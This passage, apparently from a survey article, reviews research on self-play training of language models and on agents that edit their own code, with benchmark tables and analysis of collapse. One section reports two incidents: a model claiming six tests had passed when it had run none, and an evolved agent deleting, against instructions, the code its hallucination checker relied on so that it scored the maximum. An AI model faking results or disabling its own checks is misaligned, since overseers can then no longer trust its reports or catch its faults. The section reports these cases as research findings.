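
R = (1 − s) × G

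Here s is the solver's pass rate on the new theorem, and G is the Guide's score, between 0 and 1, for how relevant and clearly stated the theorem is. The first factor becomes 0 if the solver never succeeds or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% in its batch. A theorem that the solver proves in two of eight attempts usually earns 0.75 if the Guide scores it 1, but 0.15 if the Guide scores it 0.2.

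The Guide is a frozen copy of the starting model, and nothing outside corrects its judgement during training, so it is intrinsic under the hidden-outside test, like the judge in J-Zero. But before training began, Bailey and colleagues watched a long trial run, looked for flaws in the proposer's theorems, and revised the Guide's prompt to penalize those flaws. They also trained it on 2,048 examples from GPT-4.1 mini so it would reliably use the right output format.

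| | SOAR | GASP | Self-guided self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the proposer see the targets? | No | Only when writing the easier variant | Yes |
| What does the proposer earn reward for? | The solver's gain on the targets | A suitable pass rate | A suitable pass rate and the Guide's approval |
| What determines whether a practice answer is right? | The proposer's own answer | Program execution | Lean |
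| Does the solver practise on the targets during self-play? | No | No | Yes |

### How much the targets add

Jana and colleagues tested GASP on 216 newer LiveCodeBench problems. The first two trained models in this table used self-play alone:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B before training | 13.6 | 29.7 |
| Absolute Zero | 17.5 | 31.2 |
| GASP | 18.3 | 33.7 |
| Reinforcement learning on the 601 real problems | 18.9 | 33.1 |
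| GASP plus the real problems | 19.9 | 34.5 |

GASP beat unguided self-play by 2.5 points in pass@20, which amounts to five or six problems. It beat training on real problems by about one problem, and at pass@1 it was slightly behind.

The comparison with Absolute Zero is also uneven. Jana and colleagues ran GASP three times and reported each run's checkpoint with the best pass@20 on these same 216 problems. For Absolute Zero, they used one published checkpoint, which its developers had chosen for its overall performance on several benchmarks. But GASP ran for only about 50 rounds, compared with 350 for Absolute Zero, and was still improving when it stopped.

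GASP also solved 11 of the 146 targets in at least one of its three runs, while the other methods solved none. That zero partly reflects how the targets were chosen, because Jana and colleagues had excluded every problem that those methods could solve. Fresh runs of the same methods might solve a few of the remaining problems by luck. GASP often solved a target at one checkpoint and failed it at the next, so it could not yet solve these problems reliably.

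Self-guided self-play provides better evidence about the value of showing targets to the proposer, because Bailey and colleagues removed parts of their own system one at a time. They used 3,323 theorems and measured the cumulative solve rate, which is the share of these theorems that the solver has proved at least once so far. To estimate where each version would level off, they fitted the curve

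R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / [1 + (C_mid/C)ᴮ]

C is the number of responses generated so far, R₀ is the initial solve rate, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the value of C at which the solver has made half the total gain, and B controls how quickly the curve approaches the ceiling.

The full system's fitted ceiling was 7% higher than that of the best ordinary reinforcement learning method, which trained on the 3,323 theorems without any invented ones. After 6.3 million responses, or about 1,900 per theorem, the 7-billion-parameter solver had proved more of the theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model did with four attempts at each. This shows what long training can achieve, but not that the smaller model is better when both get the same number of attempts.

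| Version | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Proposer sees no targets and has no Guide | No better than ordinary reinforcement learning |
| Proposer sees targets but does not learn | Better than ordinary reinforcement learning, worse than the two versions below |
| Proposer sees targets and learns, but has no Guide | Fitted ceiling of 65.5% |
| Full system | Fitted ceiling of 67.1% |

Most of the gain came from showing the proposer unsolved theorems. Without them, it still produced many theorems that were difficult for the solver, but practising on these did not help with the targets. The proposer also needed to keep learning. When Bailey and colleagues froze it, the solver soon mastered the kinds of theorems the proposer wrote and had less and less left to practise on.

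The Guide's own contribution is harder to establish from the fitted ceilings. Adding the Guide raised the ceiling by 1.6 points, but refitting the curve to random halves of the data moved the ceiling by about 1.1, and leaving out the last 30% of the run lowered it by 1.6%. The full system had solved more theorems than the version without a Guide at every point in training, which is better evidence that the Guide helps.

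Without the Guide, more than 80% of the proposer's theorems eventually had conclusions made of alternatives joined by "or", compared with less than 10% of the targets. The conclusions of the proposer's theorems were also nearly ten times as long. The solver could prove more of these theorems than of those written under the Guide, so it had more to practise on, yet it solved fewer targets. The number of problems at a suitable difficulty is therefore a poor measure of a curriculum's quality.

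Even with targets and a Guide, self-play can stall because of how the solver learns. In one version, Bailey and colleagues trained the solver with CISPO, a group-relative update. The solver's answers soon varied so little that it solved almost every theorem either always or never. The proposer earns no reward in either case, so it stopped learning, and the final solve rate was about the same as without self-play. The main system avoids this by training the solver only on successful proofs of theorems that it solves at most half the time.

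GASP's simpler variants, in which the proposer wrote a single problem for each target instead of a lemma and a lift, fit the same pattern. Their pass@20 was 32.4% with a reward for medium difficulty and 33.4% with a reward for high difficulty, compared with 31.2% for Absolute Zero. The second stage seemed to matter more for solving the targets themselves, since the variant rewarded for high difficulty solved only 2 of them.

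Targets didn't guarantee variety, however. GASP rejects a new problem if its text is too similar to an earlier one. Without that rule, average performance fell only slightly, to 33.0%, but results varied much more between runs because some proposers began generating repetitive problems.

### Examples and documents instead of targets

A system can also keep its proposer close to human material without giving it target problems to work toward. R-Few, the method in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, adds human-written examples to R-Zero. The proposer gets zero to five examples from a small pool before writing each question. The solver then trains on medium-difficulty questions, both new and human-written.

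The pool contains 1% or 5% of WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions from the web. Even the smaller pool therefore holds about 2,300 questions. The table gives average scores over nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning:

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% of WebInstruct | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% of WebInstruct | 50.7 | 56.7 |
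| SPICE | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| General-Reasoner, all of WebInstruct | 54.3 | 56.0 |

With the larger model, R-Few scored slightly higher than a model trained on twenty times as many human questions, but with the smaller model it scored 3.6 points lower. R-Few's lead over R-Zero doesn't show how much the examples improved the proposer, because the solver also trained on them directly.

SPICE uses documents. Its proposer reads a passage from a large collection and writes a question whose answer is in the text. The document therefore supplies both the subject and the correct answer, which removes R-Zero's reliance on majority votes. The proposer's reward is

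r = exp[−(v − 0.25)² / 0.02]

for a valid question, where v is the variance of the solver's results. If each result is a pass or a fail, v is p(1 − p), so the reward is 1 at a pass rate of one half and about 0.28 at a pass rate of 0.1.

SPICE did better than R-Few with the smaller model and worse with the larger one. SPICE's developers reported its scores, while the R-Few team ran R-Zero and R-Few themselves, so small differences between SPICE and the other two methods mean little. The results suggest that varied outside material can improve self-play even when nobody has specified a hard problem to solve. However, SPICE does not reward its proposer for favoring passages that would help with a particular goal.

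### Costs, noise and the choice of targets

SOAR needs a lot of compute because it measures improvement directly. Each round requires at least sixteen short training runs, so 200 rounds require at least 3,200. One full run took 48 to 60 hours on 32 high-end GPUs to train a model with only three billion parameters and produce at most 256 promotion questions. GASP and self-guided self-play avoid these repeated training runs, but their proposers can only estimate which problems will help.

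The reward is also noisy. One more correct answer among the 64 hard problems raises a solver's measured accuracy by 1.6 points, more than the average gain of 1 point needed to keep a new solver. Jana and colleagues add that the reward can be sparse when the targets are extremely hard, because the solver may not succeed on any of them, whichever practice problems it trains on. SOAR is sensitive to smaller choices too. When the proposer wrote each question and its answer in two separate steps, no run replaced the solver more than once, and pass@32 on MATH was between 8.0% and 11.4%, about the same as with direct training.

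A reward for improvement also depends on how one measures improvement. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) describes tutoring models rewarded for how much a simulated student learns. How the researchers measured learning determined whether the reward favoured teaching the student or simply telling it the answer. SOAR tests the solver after only ten steps, or slightly more once it has improved. This favours problems that help quickly over those that would help only after more practice, even though the slower ones may be better stepping stones.

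The experiments with SOAR, GASP, self-guided self-play, R-Few and SPICE all used models with eight billion parameters or fewer, and most of these models were trained only a few times. Sundaram's *Self-improving at the Frontier of Learnability* mentions new results with 8-billion-parameter models that follow the same trends, but gives no figures. Bailey and colleagues expect a larger proposer to write better problems, which is plausible, but they did not test it. A stronger solver would also need harder targets, because it would already solve many of the ones used in these experiments.

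Somebody has to find those targets, which can take considerable work. Yang and colleagues point out that even when people stop judging individual answers, they still supply a system's objectives and initial data. Bailey and colleagues started with 5,000 theorems and discarded a third after GPT-5 mini judged that errors in translating them into Lean had made them impossible to prove. The set also needs updating as the solver improves, and Jana and colleagues leave open what should replace a target once the solver has reached it.

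The three designs need different information about their targets. SOAR needs the correct answers because its reward depends on how many targets the solver gets right, so it cannot target a problem whose answer nobody knows. GASP's proposer needs only the text of a problem. Self-guided self-play needs a precise statement in Lean, which can then check any proof the solver finds. It could work toward a theorem that nobody has proved, if someone can state the theorem correctly and the proposer can find useful steps toward it.

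## Does the reward or the filter on training problems keep self-play stable?

Self-play can fail because the system trains on bad problems or because it rewards bad answers. Most attempts to prevent collapse change the reward, for instance by penalising overconfident answers. In May 2026 Pu and colleagues argued that the filter on training problems matters more. Their system kept learning with a strict filter, even when the solver was rewarded only for agreeing with itself. On Python tasks, the system collapsed without a strict filter even when the reward was based on true answers.

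### One system in seven versions

Pu and colleagues trained a single four-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B-Base, as both proposer and solver for up to 700 steps. The proposer writes a short Python program and an input, and the solver predicts what the program will print. The researchers varied three parts of the system:

- **Solver's reward.** A grounded solver earns 1 for matching the executor's output and 0 otherwise. An intrinsic solver earns the share of its sixteen attempts that gave the same answer, which is the soft vote from the multiplication example.
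- **Proposer's reward.** The proposer earns 1 − p, where p is the solver's pass rate over eight fresh attempts. A grounded proposer measures p against the executor's output, and an intrinsic proposer measures it against the output that it claimed itself.
- **Filter.** When on, it admits only programs that give the same output on two runs. When off, it admits anything the software can parse.

Python itself might cause collapse, because the model has already seen a lot of Python and some programs print different things on different runs. Pu and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment in a small counterpart language with fifteen operators. Expressions in this language, such as MAX(x, NEG(y)), take two integers and always return the same integer for the same inputs, unless they fail, for example by dividing by zero.

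The table gives accuracy on held-out problems:

| Proposer | Solver | Filter | Python | Twin language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Grounded | Grounded | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Grounded | Intrinsic | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Intrinsic | Intrinsic | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Grounded | Grounded | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Intrinsic | Grounded | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Grounded | Intrinsic | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
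| Intrinsic | Intrinsic | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

They did not run the eighth combination, an intrinsic proposer and a grounded solver with the filter on.

On Python, self-play led to learning with the filter and collapse without it. With the filter on, grounding both rewards added only 0.04. The solver's reward mattered more in the twin language, where, without the filter, solvers with grounded rewards stayed near their starting accuracy and those with intrinsic rewards fell well below it. The claim that no reward is sufficient without the filter therefore holds only for Python.

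The gains in the twin language are also small. The test had 150 expressions, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.04. The test is precise enough to establish the two collapses, but not to distinguish 0.60 from 0.58.

### Two routes to collapse

An intrinsic solver collapses when its attempts converge on a shared wrong answer. Pu and colleagues track this with the difference between its average agreement reward and its true accuracy:

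gap = average agreement reward − share of answers that are correct

In the multiplication example, the average agreement reward was 17/32 and the accuracy was 3/8, so the gap was about 0.16. The gap would be 0 if all eight attempts gave the correct answer, 408, and 1 if all eight gave the wrong answer, 398. In both unfiltered Python runs with an intrinsic solver, the gap reached about 1 within roughly 200 steps.

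Pu and colleagues found that bad tasks earned an intrinsic solver high reward, and so had a large influence on training, because its answers could agree most easily on ambiguous tasks. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example of what can result. After 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions, a model correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. All its attempts gave the same answer, so they all earned full reward.

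A grounded solver collapses for a different reason. Without the filter, the proposer writes programs whose output depends on arbitrary details, such as the order in which Python lists the items in a set. The executor's output is then one of several possible outputs, so the solver's reward becomes uninformative. The proposer's reward may encourage such programs, because the solver fails every time on a program with an unpredictable output, and the proposer receives the full 1 − p. Absolute Zero, by contrast, gives its proposer no reward for a task that the solver never solves.

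The twin language cannot produce ambiguous outputs, which explains why grounded solvers remained stable there without the filter. It is less clear why intrinsic solvers collapsed. The filter in that language removes only expressions that fail to return a value. These expressions have no right answer, so an intrinsic solver earns full reward for agreeing on any answer. Perhaps a modest number of them is enough to start the collapse.

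### A grounded proposer with an intrinsic solver

On Python without the filter, the intrinsic solver collapsed faster when the proposer was grounded. Pu and colleagues call this the "Grounded Proposer Paradox". They suggest that a grounded proposer writes cleaner programs, which make it easier for the solver's attempts to converge.

Another possible explanation is that the reward formula gives a grounded proposer the most reward when the solver is wrong. In the multiplication example, the proposer would receive 5/8, rising to 1 once all eight attempts gave 398. The formula therefore favours tasks where the solver's majority answer is wrong, which are the tasks where an agreement reward does the most harm. Neither explanation is complete without the filter, because the same pair of rewards reached 0.67 with the filter on.

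The evidence for the paradox is weak. It rests on the speed of collapse in two Python runs that both ended below 0.01, and Pu and colleagues do not report how much such runs vary. In the twin language, the run with the grounded proposer ended with higher accuracy (0.38 compared with 0.18).

### How much the filter can leak

Pu and colleagues then kept both rewards intrinsic and let a fixed share of the failed programs through the filter. When they let 5% through, the gap between agreement and accuracy during training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on held-out programs barely changed, from 0.674 to 0.668. Held-out accuracy was 0.651 when they let 20% through and 0.004 when they let 40% through.

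A broader average over several kinds of test did not reveal the collapse with a 40% leak, when it was 0.329, compared with 0.313 at the start. It fell below its starting value only with a 70% leak. The training gap was therefore the earliest sign of the collapse, although measuring it requires the executor's answers.

A follow-up experiment casts doubt on whether a 5% leak is harmless. Pu and colleagues trained with the strict filter for 150 steps and then introduced the leak. By step 500, accuracy was 0.481, compared with 0.686 for the run that kept the strict filter. It would be odd if a leak did more harm when it started later, so the difference may be largely chance variation between runs.

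The percentages also depend on how often the proposer fails. If 80 of 100 proposed programs pass the check, a 5% leak adds one bad program to 80 good ones. If only 20 pass, the same leak adds four bad programs to 20 good ones.

The strict filter prevented collapse but did not keep the system improving. Progress slowed after about 160 steps and stopped after about 440, by which time the solver was mostly practising on stored tasks. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs entered the pool. Pu and colleagues attribute this to the requirement that tasks be of suitable difficulty. Leaks of up to 20% did not enlarge the pool.

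### The filter is an external anchor

The filter relies on the executor, so it is an external anchor under the hidden-outside test. Even the version with two intrinsic rewards depended on the executor to decide which tasks it could train on. The experiment therefore compares different placements of the anchor. Python accuracy fell to 0.002 when both rewards relied on the executor but the filter did not, and rose to 0.67 when only the filter relied on it.

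This result is striking because the filter shows the system only that a program runs reproducibly, not what it prints. But every stable Python run had the executor in its filter, so the experiment provides no evidence that self-play can stay stable without an anchor.

Testing whether the filter needs an external anchor would require a filter that doesn't use the executor, such as one where the model predicts whether a program will behave consistently. The closest existing case is R-Zero, which selects questions by how many of the solver's answers match. Its scores fell after the third iteration. R-Zero differs in too many other ways to isolate the filter's effect, but the decline is consistent with the filter needing an anchor.

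Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, make a related argument mathematically. Let X be the ability that the system is trying to acquire and Pₜ the model's weights after round t. If nothing in the loop carries outside information about X, then

I(Pₜ₊₁; X) ≤ I(Pₜ; X)

where I is mutual information. The weights can keep or lose information about X but cannot gain any. An executor in the filter breaks the assumption, because which programs survive depends on how Python actually behaves. The inequality does not put a ceiling on test scores, however, since sharpening can raise accuracy by making better use of information that the weights already contain.

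### Well-posed problems can still lead to collapse

Majority-vote training can fail even on human-written problems with definite answers. Such problems resemble the output of a very good filter, which suggests that filtering alone is not enough to keep training stable. Even the most stable run by He and colleagues collapsed after about 1,000 steps. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports sharp declines in three Qwen models trained by majority vote on the MATH problems.

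Pu and colleagues' runs stopped at 700 steps, so their filter may have only delayed collapse. Their task may also suit voting unusually well. A model can often work out a short program's output line by line, so its most common answer is more likely to be right.

A grounded reward on fixed problems does not guarantee stability either. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained models with three and seven billion parameters on competitive-programming tasks, with rewards from a code grader. Success rates rose within tens of steps and then fell, sometimes almost to zero. Penalties for moving too far from earlier weights did not prevent the decline. A different training algorithm with additional controls did better in two of three runs, so the way the model is updated is probably part of the problem.

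Pu and colleagues' intrinsic solvers remained stable for hundreds of steps with only the filter grounded, and Lin's models collapsed even though their tasks were fixed and their reward was grounded. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) therefore oversimplifies when it describes collapse as the default if either the filter or the grounding of the reward fails.

### Questions that only look different

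*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, ICML 2026) attributes R-Zero's decline to repetition. R-Zero penalises questions with similar wording only within the current batch, so its proposer can return to questions from earlier iterations. The proposer can also reuse a method in a new story, for instance by replacing a puzzle about the legs of chickens and rabbits with one about the wheels of cars and motorcycles. The paper calls this the "diversity illusion".

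Their remedy compares solution methods instead of wording:

1. A separate coding model translates each question into a short Python program that would solve it, with neutral names such as x and n1 in place of chickens and rabbits.
2. An encoder turns the program into a list of numbers, so that the system can measure how similar two programs are.
3. The system compares each new question with a memory of questions from earlier iterations and subtracts a penalty from the proposer's reward.
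4. The solver's training set includes some old questions, which make up 30% of the total, to reduce forgetting.

The memory penalty is

P = ½ max(0, m − 0.5) + ½ max(0, a − 0.25)

where m is the new question's similarity to its closest match in memory and a is its average similarity to everything there. If m is 0.9 and a is 0.35, the penalty is 0.25. The reward for suitable difficulty is at most 0.5 in this system, so the penalty would remove at least half of it. A second penalty covers similar questions within the same batch.

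The table gives average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 49.2 |
| R-Zero, three iterations | 49.1 | 54.7 |
| R-Zero, five iterations | 42.9 | 53.1 |
| R-Diverse, three iterations | 50.7 | 55.4 |
| R-Diverse, five iterations | 52.6 | 56.5 |

After three iterations, R-Diverse had a modest lead over R-Zero. Most of its advantage came later, as it kept improving while R-Zero declined. With the smaller model, removing the memory component lowered the final score to 49.6, and going back to comparing questions by their wording lowered it to 50.5.

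Li and colleagues also had GPT-4o compare new questions with their closest matches from earlier iterations. The share it judged to be duplicates rose from 71% to 84% for R-Zero and fell from 59% to 53% for R-Diverse. They told GPT-4o to count any two questions that needed the same core technique as duplicates, which inflates all four figures, so the opposite trends are better evidence than the percentages themselves.

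R-Diverse still uses majority-vote labels, so its results are evidence that changing the reward can prolong self-play. But its penalty works by changing which questions the solver trains on, so the two diagnoses are compatible. Running a program can confirm that it has a definite output, but not whether the solver has practised the same method repeatedly. SOAR's questions stayed varied without an explicit penalty.

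Five iterations of R-Diverse amount to only 75 training steps for the solver. Wang, Li and colleagues ran six methods, including R-Diverse and Absolute Zero, for fifteen rounds on the smaller model. All six improved, levelled off and then declined. Absolute Zero uses the executor for both filtering and grading, so its decline suggests that even this combination does not keep self-play stable indefinitely.

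In the loop they examined most closely, accuracy on held-out MATH problems peaked at 43.0% in round 4 and fell to 28.9% by round 15. The number of different correct solutions per problem fell by almost half after the peak. The paper describes this loop as R-Zero with its original settings, but according to its appendix, the loop compares answers with the true ones, so it is unclear which reward caused the decline.

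The same experiments support the repetition diagnosis. After each round, the researchers trained a small language model on that round's questions and answers, then measured how much worse it predicted the next round's. In all six methods, this difference fell below a tenth of its first value one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping once it had stayed that low for two rounds gave an average accuracy of 46.3%, compared with 39.0% without early stopping. Because this signal is intrinsic, a system can decide when to stop without held-out answers.

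### What self-play adds to the starting model

Even when self-play is stable, it can make a model only more reliable at things it could already do. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) checks for this in Absolute Zero's 3B and 7B coding models by comparing pass@k before and after training.

Suppose a model solves each of two problems 10% of the time. Its pass@1 is 10%, and its pass@100 is nearly 100% because it almost certainly solves both problems within a hundred attempts. If training raises its success rate on one problem to 60% and lowers it on the other to 0.1%, pass@1 triples to 30%, but pass@100 falls to about 55%. Chae and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern. The trained models did better than the original models with few attempts and worse with many, but the difference with many attempts was not statistically significant.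 Self-play had mostly made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve, without clearly narrowing the range of problems they could solve.

Chae and colleagues also argue that Absolute Zero can never go beyond the original model. Training reweights the answers that the model samples, so an answer with zero probability stays at zero. This limit is weak in practice, because language models give almost every answer some tiny probability. They therefore add a bound on how much the total probability of very unlikely answers can grow in one step. But growth of 10% per step would multiply that probability by almost 14,000 in a hundred steps. The argument also treats each problem separately, whereas training a neural network on one problem can change its answers to others.

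Chae and colleagues' results fit Pu and colleagues' view that the filter matters more than the proposer's reward. Chae and colleagues replaced Absolute Zero's formula for that reward with 1 − 2|p − ½|, which is highest for tasks that the solver gets right half the time, as R-Zero's reward is meant to be. Validation accuracy fell by 2%, and the variety of the model's outputs declined about as fast as before. Keeping the proposer fixed slowed that decline, probably because the model was then trained only as the solver.

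## What do agents that rewrite themselves gain and lose from a benchmark?

Self-play changes a model's weights by training it on tasks. An agent can also improve by editing its scaffold, the code around the model. It then needs a way to tell whether the edited version is better.

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change would raise its expected success. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that such proofs are impossible in practice. For example, a tool for running tests might confuse a programming agent whose model is used to a different setup, even though the tool seems certain to help. The paper's system therefore makes each change first, then measures the result on a benchmark.

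### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The system starts with a single programming agent. It consists of a language model whose weights never change, a tool for running commands, and a tool for viewing and overwriting whole files. Each round has five steps:

1. The program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a benchmark task that it failed, and describes one general improvement.
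3. The parent makes this improvement to a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The program tests the child on ten benchmark tasks, and on more if it does well enough.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where α is the share of tasks it solves and n is the number of working children it already has. Suppose the archive holds three agents. The original solves 20% of tasks and has nine children, another solves 50% and has four, and a recent one solves 40% and has none. Their weights are 0.005, 0.100 and 0.269. The recent agent is therefore the parent 72% of the time, the best agent 27% and the original about 1%.

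The factor 1/(1 + n) is an intrinsic exploration bonus, like the bonuses based on visit counts used in Atari games. The benchmark anchors the rest of the process, because it supplies the score α and the failures that guide each edit. The agents cannot change the tests or the rule for choosing parents.

### What the archive and the self-editing add

After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real issues from open-source Python projects, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search. The gain was smaller on the full benchmark, from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had found ways to edit part of a file instead of replacing all of it, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best.

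Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran reduced versions of the system:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Parent is always the highest-scoring agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the original agent made every edit, the system still achieved 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench, so most of the improvement did not require agents that were getting better at editing. The archive mattered more, because without it one poor edit made every later improvement harder.

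The version that always chose the highest-scoring parent is the closest test of the stepping-stone argument, since it kept an archive but never built on a weaker agent. It finished about ten points behind the full system on SWE-bench. In the full system's run, two ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their parents.

Missing repeats and unequal budgets weaken these comparisons. The full system averaged 40.7% over three Polyglot runs, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but the researchers report no repeats for the reduced versions or for SWE-bench. Although all versions ran for the same number of rounds, a run of the full system on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 each for the version without an archive and the one without self-editing.

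Some of the improvements carried over to other tests and models. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the original agent's score, and the one developed on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet as its model, the SWE-bench agent solved 59.5% of tasks, compared with 19.0% for the original agent using the same model. But the Polyglot agent, developed with OpenAI's o3-mini, scored little more than one point above the original agent when either of two Claude models replaced o3-mini in both.

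### An agent that disabled the detector

In another experiment, Zhang, Hu and colleagues used the same system to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which sometimes wrote out an imaginary tool call and result when its input was very long. In one case it reported that six tests had passed, although it had run none.

To detect this, the scaffold added special markers to the log whenever the agent actually used a tool. A checking program then searched the model's own text for these markers, because finding them there would show that the model was imitating a tool call. On each of three tasks, an agent could earn one point for not imitating calls and another for using real tools throughout, and its score was the average across the tasks.

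One agent scored 1.67 by legitimate means, such as removing imaginary calls from the output. Another reached the maximum of 2.0 after only two edits, but it had deleted the code that wrote the markers the checker looked for, despite instructions not to change them. The model still had the fault, but the checker could no longer detect it.

The researchers had hidden the checking program from the agents, and they found that this kind of cheating was more common when the program was visible. But the checker relied on markers produced by code that the agents could edit, so under the hidden-outside test, that part of the measurement was inside the system. Selection by score alone would have favored the cheating agent. People discovered the problem by examining what the agent had changed.

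### Letting agents edit the editor

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the step that decides what to improve and designed it for programming. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes this step editable too. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which can rewrite both the task agent and itself. The language model, the tests and the rule for choosing parents stay fixed in the main experiments.

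On the full Polyglot benchmark, hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to that of the Darwin Gödel Machine. The larger differences appeared outside programming. In one task, agents predicted whether a conference would accept a research paper. In another, they wrote reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives the median score of five runs on held-out tests, after 100 rounds:

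| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Existing human-designed solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The lead over the hand-adapted version is not statistically significant. The result does support the claim that an editable meta agent can replace the work of adapting the system to each new task.

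The starting score of 0.0 for paper review also exaggerates the improvement. The agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so fixing the format could raise the score sharply without improving the agent's judgement. The benchmark rewards only agreement with the conference's decision, so it doesn't measure whether an agent could write a useful review.

In the robot task, the agents practised writing rewards for walking forward, then were tested on writing a reward that would raise the robot's body as high as possible. The human-designed reward was based directly on height. Hyperagents did better by writing rewards that almost always taught the robot to jump, while the hand-adapted system's rewards often taught it only to stand tall. As with the simulated bird that had to find worms, the best reward for learning differed from the measure used to score the result.

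Zhang, Zhao and colleagues then tested whether the meta agents had become better at improving other agents. They froze meta agents from the paper review and robot runs and gave them 50 rounds to improve a new task agent that graded solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The task agent's score rose from 0.0 to 0.62, whereas the median gain with the original meta agent was zero. The transferred meta agents had features such as a record of past scores and a memory of which changes had helped or hurt.

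This is good evidence of a transferable skill, although the grading agent also started from zero because of its format. It is weaker evidence of acceleration. When the meta agents could keep changing for 200 rounds, hyperagents with earlier experience reached 0.640 and those without it reached 0.610, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) likewise describes it as unclear how well such loops can make frontier AI research more efficient.

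### Practising the search on old records

Judging a new way of searching takes many attempts. *Dream-RSI* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reduces this work by reusing records of earlier searches. Each record is a tree of scored attempts, in which every branch continues an earlier attempt. A search policy decides which branches to extend, how many to work on at once and when to stop.

Between rounds of real search, a language model rewrites the policy's code and tests each version on the recorded trees. During a test, the program reveals the stored scores along the branches the policy chooses. If a tree holds 100 attempts, a policy that finds the best attempt after 20 earns 0.8, and one that takes 80 earns 0.2. A penalty is then applied for working on too few branches at once. The highest-scoring policy runs the next real search.

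These replays need no new measurements, but every score in them came from a fixed evaluator, so the policy still depends on an external anchor. A replay also cannot show what an unexplored branch would have produced, so the policy that does best on old trees may not improve the search on new ones.

In one experiment, Dream-RSI improved the scaffold of Claude Opus 4.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out through a computer's command line. With two attempts per task, the number of successful attempts rose from 129 to 144 out of 178 (from 0.7247 to 0.8090). The researchers selected and scored the scaffold on the same 89 tasks. They did not run a comparison with a fixed search policy, because it would have cost more than $100,000.

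They did make this comparison on a statistical computing task, where the aim was a faster program. The average running time on six held-out datasets was 2,931 milliseconds with the changing policy and 3,587 with the fixed one, and the search needed 317 model calls instead of 550. But the changing policy's program was slower on five of the six datasets, and one very large dataset dominated the average. With a different model, the changing policy led to a faster program on five of the six.

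### An open goal, a named skill or a benchmark

*RSI-Env* (Qu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) varies how much the agent knows about its target. The agent starts as Qwen3.8-27B with a minimal scaffold and can edit the scaffold, train the model or both. A run has up to ten rounds of three hours each, and each accepted version carries out the next round.

Under the open goal, the instructions ask the agent to improve its capabilities, choose its own direction and avoid getting worse at anything. Other runs name a broad skill, such as reasoning. Neither kind of run reveals a benchmark. In the remaining runs, the agent knows which benchmark it should improve on and can request its scores. The table shows the final results as percentages:

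| Goal | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 tasks) | SimpleQA (500 questions) | GPQA Diamond (198 questions) | AIME 2026 (30 problems) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any changes | 12.4 | 82.0 | 65.2 | 53.3 |
| Open | 9.0 | 77.2 | 73.2 | 56.7 |
| Reasoning | 6.7 | 80.0 | 69.2 | 53.3 |
| Tool use | 14.6 | 80.0 | 70.2 | 70.0 |
| Knowledge | 5.6 | 88.0 | 53.0 | 66.7 |
| The benchmark in that column | 18.0 | 65.6 | – | 60.0 |

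Terminal-Bench figures are pass@3, which here means the share of tasks solved at least once in three attempts. The other figures are averages over three attempts. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions. The three scores in the bottom row come from three separate runs.

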